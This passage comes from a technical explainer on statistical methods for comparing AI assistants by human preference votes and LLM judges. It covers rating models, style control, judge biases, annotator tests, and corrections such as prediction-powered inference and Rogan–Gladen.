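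The wider interval runs from about −4 to 60 points. With a lead of 28 points, people would still prefer the other system 46% of the time, though a lead of that size can look substantial on a leaderboard.

The model can compare two systems indirectly, through their results against other systems. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time. Real preferences don't always follow this pattern, as the results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus showed. Chiang and colleagues note that "robust" standard errors remain valid for large samples even when the model is wrong. In that case, the errors describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but those scores may still predict a particular match badly.

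Arena originally used the Elo system, which adjusts both models' ratings after every vote, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed model. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better estimates from a complete set of votes. The company could use the same software, LMArena's open-source *Arena-Rank*, which also adjusts for some models appearing in more comparisons than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Even if all those votes were independent, the rating of a model that won about half of them would have a margin of error of around 20 points either way.

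Ties need a rule here as well. Zilinskas and colleagues drop them, while *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side. If 40 people prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 call a tie, A leads by 50 Elo points under the first rule and 35 under the second.

### Style control

The candidate tends to write longer answers with more headings and lists. The company decided to leave these visible, so it may now want to know how much they contributed to the result. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate this by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

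> log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × (length difference) + γ₂ × (difference in lists) + …

Headings and bold text have similar terms. Each difference is relative, which for length means (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 count as very different. The model estimates the γ values and the strengths together from the votes. The strengths then show how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

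Suppose the candidate's answer is longer on 160 of the 200 prompts, where it wins 58% of votes, and shorter by a similar proportion on the other 40, where it wins 38%. It then wins the same 54% overall as before. With a single term for length, the model estimates that the candidate would win only 48% of votes between equally long answers. If the candidate's answers were always longer by the same proportion, the company could not separate the effect of length from the candidate's other qualities.

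Huang and colleagues list the values that Arena published in 2024 for the effects of length and formatting on votes. A difference in length of one standard deviation was enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate. Lists, headings and bold text had much smaller effects. On Huang and colleagues' own website, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Lists had the largest estimated effect in their first round of voting, and length did in the second. The values vary with the voters and models, so the company shouldn't use Arena's.

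Style control can change a ranking a great deal. When Li and colleagues introduced it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially and GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models. Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025. In Huang and colleagues' first round, Nvidia's own version of a model scored 1,182 and the best version trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. With style control, they scored 1,095 and 1,094. On Compar:IA's leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

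The case for it is that longer answers and those with more bold text attract votes without necessarily helping anyone more, and a developer can add headings far more easily than knowledge. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 7% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. Formatting may influence people less as they read more. However, voters choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions or habits.

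The objection to this method is that style can be part of what makes an answer good. A longer answer may be more complete, and numbered steps are easier to follow while cleaning shoes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell padding from useful detail, because longer answers may also have better content. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. This raises the same difficulty, since a kind tone is much of what makes a condolence letter helpful.

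Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings reflect models' capabilities better than raw rankings by comparing both with seven capability benchmarks. Adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The raw ranking matched each benchmark slightly better than the ranking adjusted for formatting, although every difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The comparison lacked several of the models that moved furthest on the live leaderboard, but it does not support the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability. The researchers recommend publishing both raw and adjusted rankings.

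Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it went back to plain Bradley–Terry for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added a term to correct for an advantage that the left-hand model had in votes collected during ordinary chats. This is much easier to defend than correcting for style, because an answer's position on the screen isn't part of the answer.

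The raw 54% is the better estimate of perceived helpfulness for the company, which left the formatting visible to its raters for the same reason. The adjusted 48% would be useful to the team that builds the candidate, as evidence that shorter answers would win fewer votes unless they improved in some other way.

### When one average hides two groups

All these scores summarise the raters as if they were one person. A win rate of 54% could mean that everyone slightly favours the candidate, or it could come from two groups who want opposite things:

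| Raters | Share of votes | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those who like detail | 60% | 70% |
| Those who like brevity | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 54% |

More votes would narrow the interval around 54% without revealing the split, and kappa would not reveal it either. If these rates held on every prompt, kappa would be zero, just as it would be if every rater voted at random with a 54% chance of choosing the candidate. Kappa detects agreement only when raters lean together on some prompts more than on others, and here the expected vote share is the same on every prompt.

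The split does show up when the company calculates a separate win rate for each rater. Over 20 votes, chance alone moves a person's win rate by about 11 points. If all 50 raters had the same taste, their win rates would cluster around 54%. With two groups, about 30 raters would cluster around 70% and 20 around 30%.

The company should also compare groups it has reason to think will differ, such as the age groups in Petrova and colleagues' study. It needs to choose the groups before looking at the votes, because dividing 50 people in enough ways will eventually produce a difference that seems to matter. If the split in the table is real, switching everyone to the candidate would give 40% of users an assistant they usually like less. The company might do better to keep one assistant and let people choose between short and detailed answers.

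## Using a model as a rater and testing it against people

The company's 1,000 votes didn't settle whether the candidate is better. To halve the width of its confidence interval, it would need about 800 prompts and 4,000 votes. A judge model could supply that many verdicts for a fraction of the price, but the verdicts are useful only if they match what people would have chosen.

### Kinds of model rater

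The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model. The company prompts it with the user's message, both answers and an instruction, and the model writes a verdict. Manoranjan and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B this way to evaluate SHARD. The company can give the judge almost the same instruction its human raters saw. It can also add a few pairs with human verdicts as examples, or ask the judge to reason before deciding. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found that examples improved nearly all the judges they tried, but asking for reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases.

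A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single score for each response instead of a written verdict. Developers train it on pairs that people have judged, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher score. Bai and colleagues used models of this kind to score the two answers about US elections. The same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the seven-step answer about gym shoes scores 1.2 and the two-sentence answer 0.7, the model predicts that 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, of raters would choose the seven steps. Because the model scores each answer separately, their order can't affect the result. But the company can't simply give it a definition of "helpful", because it learned to score responses from the votes of the people who judged the training pairs.

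Like a prompted model, a fine-tuned judge reads both answers and gives a verdict, but its developers have trained it further on judging. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained one to compare pieces of work as professionals would. Such training can teach the judge a standard that is hard to put into an instruction, but it can also teach any biases in the example verdicts.

Developers can also combine several judges into a panel and take the majority vote or the average of their ratings. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, for example because they all rate long answers too highly, the majority is right only 75% of the time.

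### One comparison in both orders

For the gym-shoe pair, the judge's prompt contains the user's question, the company's instruction, the two answers labelled A and B, and a request to reply with one letter. In the first run, A is the current assistant's two sentences and B is the candidate's seven steps. The judge replies "B", which is a vote for the candidate. The software then swaps the answers, changes nothing else and runs the prompt again. A reply of "A" would confirm the vote. If the judge replies "B" again, it has voted once for each assistant and may favour whichever answer comes last.

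The company should then give each assistant half a vote. Dropping such pairs can make a lead look larger than it is. Suppose the judge contradicts itself on 80 of the 200 pairs and chooses the candidate in 78 of the other 120. With half votes, the candidate's win rate is 59%. Without the contradictory pairs, it is 65%, but that figure covers only the prompts on which the judge was consistent.

Some models also output a probability for each letter, which is more informative than the letter alone. If the judge gives the candidate an 80% probability in one order and 40% in the other, the company can record the average, 60%. It should also show people a sample of the pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order, because users may clearly prefer one of the responses.

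### Correcting for order

Running both orders also shows how strong a judge's position bias is. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of runs. Averaging its verdicts over both orders would turn almost every pair into a tie.

With a milder bias, averaging keeps either assistant from gaining an advantage, but it still makes the judge's preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose a judge chooses the candidate 90% of the time when its answer comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, but position has overridden some of the judge's preferences between the answers themselves. Liu and colleagues correct for this with an extended Bradley–Terry model:

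> log-odds of choosing the first answer = responsiveness × (strength of first system − strength of second) + position effect + length effect + family effect

Each judge has its own responsiveness, which is how strongly its choices follow differences in quality, and its own three bias effects. One of these, the family effect, applies to answers from the judge's own model family. In the example, the position effect raises the candidate's log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so the company can cancel it by averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, and their average of 0.67 corresponds to 66%.

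Liu and colleagues also calculate how much the simpler averaging understates a judge's responsiveness. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent responsiveness by about 1 − D², where D is the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks the first answer minus the share on which it picks the second. If a judge picks the first answer in 90% of equal pairs, D is 0.8 and the judge looks only 36% as responsive as it is. In real data, the averaged estimate for one judge, Llama-4-Scout, was 54% of the corrected estimate.

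Correcting for position effects can change which system ranks first. On votes from MT-Bench, a 2023 set of test conversations, the model ranked claude-v1 first without a position effect and GPT-4 first with one. GPT-4 also came first in human votes. But the correction can't fix a judge whose votes don't depend on the answers. On a separate set of prompts, the DeepSeek judge's estimated responsiveness was zero even after the correction.

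### Length and self-preference

People also tend to choose longer answers, so a judge that does the same isn't necessarily biased. For the company's purpose, length bias is the difference between how often the judge chooses the longer answer and how often people do on the same pairs. Suppose the judge chooses it 75% of the time and people choose it 62% of the time. If these rates are the same whichever assistant wrote the longer answer, and the candidate's answer is longer on 80% of prompts, the candidate's win rate will be 65% with the judge and 57% with people.

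The company can detect such a difference by fitting style control's length term separately to the judge's votes and the human votes. Liu and colleagues estimate the effect of length for each judge from the ratio of the two answers' lengths. Their method, like style control, can't distinguish padding from useful detail. A cleaner test is to pad an answer with sentences that repeat its content and check whether the judge's verdict changes more often than people's do.

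Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model family. Researchers test for it by checking whether the judge departs from human votes more often when one of the answers comes from that family. Patwardhan and colleagues found a sign of it in their grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Work by capable models is harder to judge, and experts also agreed less with one another about it. However, the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on models from other companies, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Lower agreement still doesn't show that the grader's errors favoured OpenAI.

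The company may be unable to detect self-preference from the judge's votes alone. If the judge belongs to the candidate's family and the current assistant doesn't, every pair contains one answer from the judge's family and one from outside it, so the votes would look the same whether the candidate was better or the judge favoured its own family. Liu and colleagues show that when there are only two families, a change in the systems' strengths can exactly offset a change in the family effects. The company therefore needs human votes or a judge unrelated to either assistant. It should also ask how the candidate was trained. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a system trained on data from a closely related model.

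Model judges and people can also favor different content. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* measured how much an answer's win rate rose when it directly fulfilled a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing. The increase was about four percentage points smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than with people, while other judges were closer to people. The gap is modest, but it would matter if the company's two assistants differed mainly in how often they refuse.

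### GDPval's experts and their automated grader

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. The 220 tasks in its public set take a professional almost seven hours on average. For each comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues gave an expert from the relevant occupation the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The expert ranked the work and explained the ranking in detail. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content, so experts may sometimes have guessed the source, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

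Each model did every task three times, and three experts compared each result with a human professional's work, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time or more. Two experts still agreed only 70.8% of the time. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they judged GPT-5's better in 23% of their ratings.

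The automated grader is much faster and cheaper than experts and agreed with them 65.7% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. They left 12 of the 220 tasks out of its results because it had no internet access, could run programs only in Python, displayed some fonts incorrectly and had trouble with sound. A company that compares short written answers wouldn't face most of these problems. The grader's agreement with experts was weaker on OpenAI's own models, and any company whose judge is related to a system under test could have the same problem.

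### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Manoranjan and colleagues report that their judge matched the majority of three crowdworkers on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons. That sounds much better than the GDPval grader's 65.7%, but the two studies measured agreement differently. So did two tests on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Compared with | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, for SHARD | Majority of three crowdworkers | A third verdict | 75.5% |
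| GPT-5-based grader, for GDPval | One expert at a time | Half agreement with a win or a loss | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o on MT-Bench, in Calderon and colleagues | Majority of experts | A third verdict | 68% |
| GPT-4 on MT-Bench, in 2023 | Experts | Left out | 85% |

The last row, from the study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, is the source of the often-repeated claim that language models agree with people more than 80% of the time. The 85% figure, which *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also quotes, leaves out all ties, and the study counted a judge's contradictory verdicts as ties. Leaving out ties can make a large difference. Suppose a judge and an expert both pick a side on 60 of 100 pairs and choose the same answer on 51 of them. On the other 40 pairs, at least one of them calls a tie, and both do so on 15. Their agreement is 85%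 without the ties and 66% with them.

GDPval's rule gives partial credit instead. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the absolute difference between their values. A grader that called every pair a tie would always score at least 50%.

Comparing a judge with a majority vote instead of a single rater also raises agreement, because majority votes contain fewer random mistakes. If one answer in each pair is better and every rater, including the judge, independently picks it 80% of the time, the judge will agree with one human rater on 68% of pairs, with a majority of three on 74%, and with a majority of five on 77%.

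Agreement rates also depend on how hard the comparisons are, and small samples make them imprecise. In GDPval, both the grader's and the experts' agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. SHARD's 75.5% is 37 of the 49 pairs on which the crowdworkers produced a majority. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 85%, which includes every other figure in the table.

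Comparing a judge with people is more informative within a single study, on the same pairs and under the same rule. By that comparison, GDPval's grader was about five points worse than an expert. The company's raters agree with one another 65% of the time, so a judge that agreed with single raters 62% of the time would be nearly as good as another rater by this measure, even though 62% sounds low.

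### Why agreement is not enough

A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still get the win rate badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement rate *r* can misstate a win rate by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Suppose the majority of raters prefers the candidate on 108 of the 200 prompts, or 54%, and the judge agrees with the majority on 160 pairs, or 80%. The result depends on which way its 40 errors fall:

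| The judge's 40 errors | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| All favour the candidate | 74% |
| Half favour each assistant | 54% |
| All favour the current assistant | 34% |

Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the misstatement equals the share of false wins minus the share of false losses. It can't exceed the total share of errors, 1 − *r*, and reaches that limit only if there are enough pairs to get wrong in one direction. For example, if people preferred the candidate on 95% of prompts, the judge could wrongly award it only the remaining 5%.

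The company should therefore report two numbers in place of one. Sensitivity is how often the judge agrees when people prefer the candidate, and specificity is how often it agrees when they prefer the current assistant. In the first row of the table, the judge's sensitivity is 100%, but its specificity is only 57%, because it is right on just 52 of the 92 pairs that the current assistant should win. (With enough pairs labelled by both people and the judge, the company can also correct for such a lean, though Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't save more than half the human labels when the judge is no better at the task than the system it evaluates.)

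The top and bottom rows are worst cases, and most judges will make some errors in each direction. But length bias causes errors mostly in one direction when one assistant writes longer answers, and self-preference does the same when one assistant comes from the same model family as the judge. The company therefore can't assume that its judge's errors will cancel out.

Rankings are even less reliable, because a judge may favour one system and penalise another. Without further assumptions, two systems' true scores must differ by more than 2 × (1 − *r*) to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. For systems two percentage points apart, agreement (*r*) must exceed 99%. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama could answer 79% of the questions correctly, but it ranked the models badly out of order. Such a judge marks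 a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong, which is most likely to lower the scores of models that are better than the judge. The same could happen on the company's factual prompts if the candidate is more accurate than the judge.

### The alternative annotator test

There is no obvious agreement rate at which a judge becomes good enough. Calderon and colleagues propose comparing it with the alternative, which is to hire another person. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For paired votes, it works as follows:

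1. Set aside one rater. On each pair, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the absent rater.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the judge's. A draw counts for both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the rater's result, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
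4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than the reduced result for the rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that, on the gym-shoe pair, three of the four remaining raters chose the candidate. If the judge also chose it and the rater left out didn't, the judge scores 75% and that rater 25%. Over 100 such pairs, say the judge scores higher on 20, the rater scores higher on 15, and they tie on 65, so the judge is at least as good on 85% of pairs and the rater on 80%. The margin of 0.1 lowers the rater's 80% to 70%, and the t-test comparing the judge's 85% with that 70% gives a p-value of about 0.007. If the results for the other raters are similar, the judge passes.

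Because of the margin, the test partly measures whether a model judge is worth using for the money it saves. A judge gets the most leeway when it is compared with experts, although errors may matter most in the tasks that need experts. Even with this leeway, none of the six 2024 models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the expert majority 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time.

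The company can't use this version, because its raters judged different pairs and the test needs the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its software draws pairs at random, with repeats allowed, and takes three human votes on each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's vote and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if alpha stays within a margin in at least 95% of repetitions. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement. The company's alpha is 0.30, so the disagreement is 0.70 and alpha could fall by up to 0.07. With enough data, a judge that agrees with single raters about 60% of the time would pass, compared with 65% agreement between people.

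Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. The number rose to 83 when each judge took a majority vote over several prompts, and to 95 when the researchers counted each judge's best prompt. The dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt, so the company can learn little from a pass on someone else's data. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between AI responses, alpha was 0.28 among people. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person, and fell to 0.24 when GPT-5.6 Terra did.

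One of the datasets, a collection of photographs, had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This suggests that the test can separate good judges from bad ones, at least on tasks with a right answer. But a pass is almost meaningless when human agreement is very low. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2.

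A judge can pass either test while ignoring minority tastes. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their scoring rule for categories always predicts the majority vote. In the earlier example with four raters who like detail and one who likes brevity, averaging the votes gave the candidate a win rate of 64%. Majority voting gave it 77%, which is also what a judge with a perfect score under that rule would report.

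A judge can also pass the test overall but fail it for a particular group. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. The company could run the test separately for younger and older raters if it has at least three votes from each group on every pair.

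### Whether judges measure the same thing as people

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* disputes the assumption behind all these tests that a judge is valid if it matches human votes. Early studies justified using model judges mainly by showing that their scores correlated with human scores. But the people who gave those scores often had vague instructions or undefined criteria, so it is unclear what the scores measured. A correlation also doesn't show which quality the people and the judge were both responding to.

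Researchers have often tested model judges on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. Its annotators saw five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5, using a written definition of fluency. In three later studies of model judges, the ratings ranged from a choice between two summaries to a score out of 100. One study used its own definition of fluency, and another gave the judge none. If a judge's scores correlate with the human scores despite these differences, both may reflect general quality rather than fluency.

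A model rater can match human ratings by accident. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model with a constant bias in one direction could match the median human rating of pairs of code samples. A model could also reproduce the overall spread of opinions without learning what drives people's choices in particular cases.

The risk for the company is that the judge may be choosing the longer answer while people choose the more complete one. Longer answers tend to be more complete, so the judge will usually agree with people, but this will stop if the next version of the candidate starts padding its answers.

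The best reply is that the company only needs to know how people would vote, so the judge's reasons don't have to match theirs. If the company compares the judge's verdicts with human votes on a random sample of its own prompts, for these two assistants, it can estimate how verdicts and votes relate on the remaining prompts. The company also gave people and the judge nearly the same instruction, which avoids the confusion over SummEval.

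This reply is convincing for the comparison the company has tested, but it doesn't apply to a new assistant or a different mix of prompts, where length and completeness may no longer go together. It also doesn't help with mistakes that people and the judge share, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge their test can't detect.

Asking the judge to explain its verdicts won't establish what influences them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out that studies of judges' explanations checked whether they were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected how the judge had reached its verdict. The company would learn more from the padding test. If the judge switches to the padded answers and people don't, the company will know that its judge rewards length and can change the judge before evaluating the next version of the candidate.

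## Combining human and model labels in one estimate

Suppose the company runs its judge on the 200 pairs that people have already rated and on 2,000 unrated pairs made from new prompts of the same kind. A majority of raters preferred the candidate in 110 of the 200 rated pairs, or 55%. The judge agrees with the majority on 99 of those 110 pairs and on 54 of the other 90, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 60%. It picks the candidate in 66% of the 2,000 new pairs. The company now has to combine these results into one win rate.

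This section uses the majority verdict because sensitivity and specificity require a single human answer for each pair. The 55% estimate from majority verdicts has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the average vote. The error is larger because each verdict counts as either 0 or 1, while vote shares can fall in between and so vary less from pair to pair.

### Four ways to combine the labels

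The simplest way to combine the labels is to count the judge as one more voter. On the 200 pairs, it picks the candidate 135 times. If the company adds those votes to the 540 that people gave the candidate, the average rises from 54% to 56.3%. The bias equals the gap between the judge and people multiplied by the judge's share of the votes, so it grows as the judge votes on more pairs. If the company counts one verdict per pair, from people for the first 200 and from the judge for the other 2,000, the candidate wins 1,430 of 2,200, or 65%, and the human verdicts have little effect because they make up only 9% of the total.

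The company could instead check the judge against people once and then let it replace them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this as common practice. Evaluators collect human ratings on a convenient sample and calculate agreement. If agreement is high enough, they discard the human ratings and use only the model's. The company's judge matches the majority on 153 of 200 pairs, or 76.5%, which many evaluators would accept. The judge's labels give a win rate of 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.9% to 68.1%. This doesn't overlap with the interval from human labels alone, which runs from 48.1% to 61.9%. The judge's interval is narrow because it describes only how the judge would vote on more pairs of this kind.

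Replacement keeps all of the judge's bias, and the company can't measure that bias once and subtract the same amount every time, because it changes with the human win rate. With these error rates, the judge's win rate is 40% plus half the human win rate. It is 12.5 points too high when people prefer the candidate 55% of the time, correct when they prefer it 80% of the time, and too low above that. The judge's win rate would also rise by only half as much as the human win rate. If a new version of the candidate raised the human win rate from 55% to 65%, the judge's would rise from 67.5% to 72.5%.

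A third way is to send people only the pairs on which the judge is uncertain, such as those where its verdict changes with the order of the answers. On the 200 pairs, the judge makes 36 errors in favour of the candidate and 11 against it. Suppose the uncertain pairs contain 24 of the 36 and nine of the 11. People correct those, but 12 errors for the candidate and two against it remain, and the win rate comes out at 60%. This method leaves the judge's confident mistakes uncorrected, and a judge biased towards long answers may make many of them. Averaging only the human labels would not help, because they would cover only the pairs on which the judge was uncertain.

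Routing can work if every pair has some chance of reaching a person and the company knows that chance. For example, it could send people a random half of the uncertain pairs and a random tenth of the confident ones, then count each human label twice in the first group and ten times in the second. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method that adjusts these chances as labels arrive, sending people more of the pairs on which their verdict is hard to predict. On data from Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. Its intervals also stay valid if the company checks the result after every label and stops when it is satisfied. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because someone who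 keeps checking is more likely to stop when chance has produced a striking result.

The fourth way is to have the judge label everything and people label a random sample. The company uses that sample to estimate how far off the judge is and correct the total. On average, this removes the judge's bias, though it keeps any bias the human raters have. It is the best choice for the company, which already has the labels it needs. The 200 pairs with both kinds of label are its calibration set, and there are three common formulas for using them.

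### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's result on the new pairs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the calibration set:

> estimate = judge's win rate on new pairs + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the calibration set)
>
> = 66.0% + (55.0% − 67.5%) = 53.5%

It assumes that the average gap between human and judge verdicts is the same on the calibration set as on the new pairs. It doesn't assume that the judge is any good, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. With *n* pairs in the calibration set and *N* new pairs, the variance is

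> Var(judge) / *N* + Var(human − judge) / *n*

A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the candidate and 0 if it favors the current assistant. The difference between the human score and the judge's is 0 on 153 pairs, +1 on 11 and −1 on 36, which gives a variance of 0.219. The human scores alone have a variance of 0.248, so subtracting the judge's scores removes only a little of the uncertainty. The first term adds most of that back because there are only 2,000 new pairs. The standard error is 3.5 points, almost the same as with human labels alone.

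The tuned version adds a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the judge counts:

> tuned estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on new pairs − judge's win rate on the calibration set)

As Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, explain, λ = 0 ignores the judge and λ = 1 gives the plain version. The value that makes the variance smallest is

> λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge))

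For the company, this is 0.124 / (1.1 × 0.219), or about 0.51. When the judge picks the candidate, people agree on 99 of 135 pairs, or 73%. When it picks the current assistant, people still prefer the candidate on 11 of 65, or 17%. Each extra judge vote for the candidate therefore predicts about 0.56 of an extra human vote. The formula reduces this to 0.51 because the 2,000 new pairs are themselves a sample. The tuned estimate is 55.0% + 0.51 × (66.0% − 67.5%), or 54.2%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 269 pairs.

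This version requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the same kinds of pairs as the rest. When λ is below 1, the estimate also depends directly on the human win rate in the calibration set, so it isn't enough for the average gap between people and the judge to be the same in the calibration set as in the rest.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A test with known error rates produces a predictable number of false positives and false negatives, so a researcher can work backwards from the share of positive results. In the company's case, a "positive" is a judge vote for the candidate. If people prefer the candidate on a share θ (theta) of pairs, then

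> judge's win rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

> θ = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
>
> = (0.66 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 52.0%

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the new pairs, but the human win rate can differ between the two. The standard error here is 6.2 points, much larger than with the 200 human labels alone. The company could get the same precision without the judge by using only 65 of those labels.

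### Why the estimates differ

Each of the three corrected estimates starts from the human figure of 55% and adjusts it by a different multiple of the same small difference. The judge picked the candidate on 67.5% of the 200 calibration pairs and 66.0% of the 2,000 new pairs, a difference of 1.5 points. This suggests that the calibration pairs happened to favor the candidate slightly more than the new pairs do.

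| Method | Multiple of the 1.5 points subtracted | Estimate | Standard error, in points | Human labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 55.0% | 3.5 | 200 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.51 | 54.2% | 3.0 | 269 |
| Prediction-powered | 1 | 53.5% | 3.5 | 205 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | 52.0% | 6.2 | 65 |
| Judge alone | – | 66.0% | 1.1 | – |

The Rogan–Gladen formula multiplies changes in the judge's win rate by 2 because that rate moves by only half a point for each point of human preference. A 1.5-point drop in the judge's win rate therefore becomes a 3-point drop in the estimated human win rate. With 200 pairs, chance alone could easily produce a 1.5-point drop, and the formula doubles that chance variation too. The tuned version uses the multiple that gives the smallest standard error.

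None of the corrected estimates is far from 55% relative to its standard error. The estimate that uses only the judge is, because it has the smallest standard error and misses by the most. Even the tuned interval, from 48.3% to 60.2%, includes 50%, so the company still can't say that the candidate is better.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order of precision holds for large samples. The plain prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and for yes-or-no labels no standard method is more precise than the tuned version. They also tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair of models and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. They kept a random 10% of the human votes for calibration, hid the rest, and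 repeated this 1,000 times. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The plain version's were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96, too wide to be useful. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals from the judge alone never contained the true win rate.

### When the old correction is the better one

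Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, because evaluators often collect a calibration set in advance and reuse it while the systems under test keep changing. The human win rate in the old set may then differ from the one the evaluator wants to estimate.

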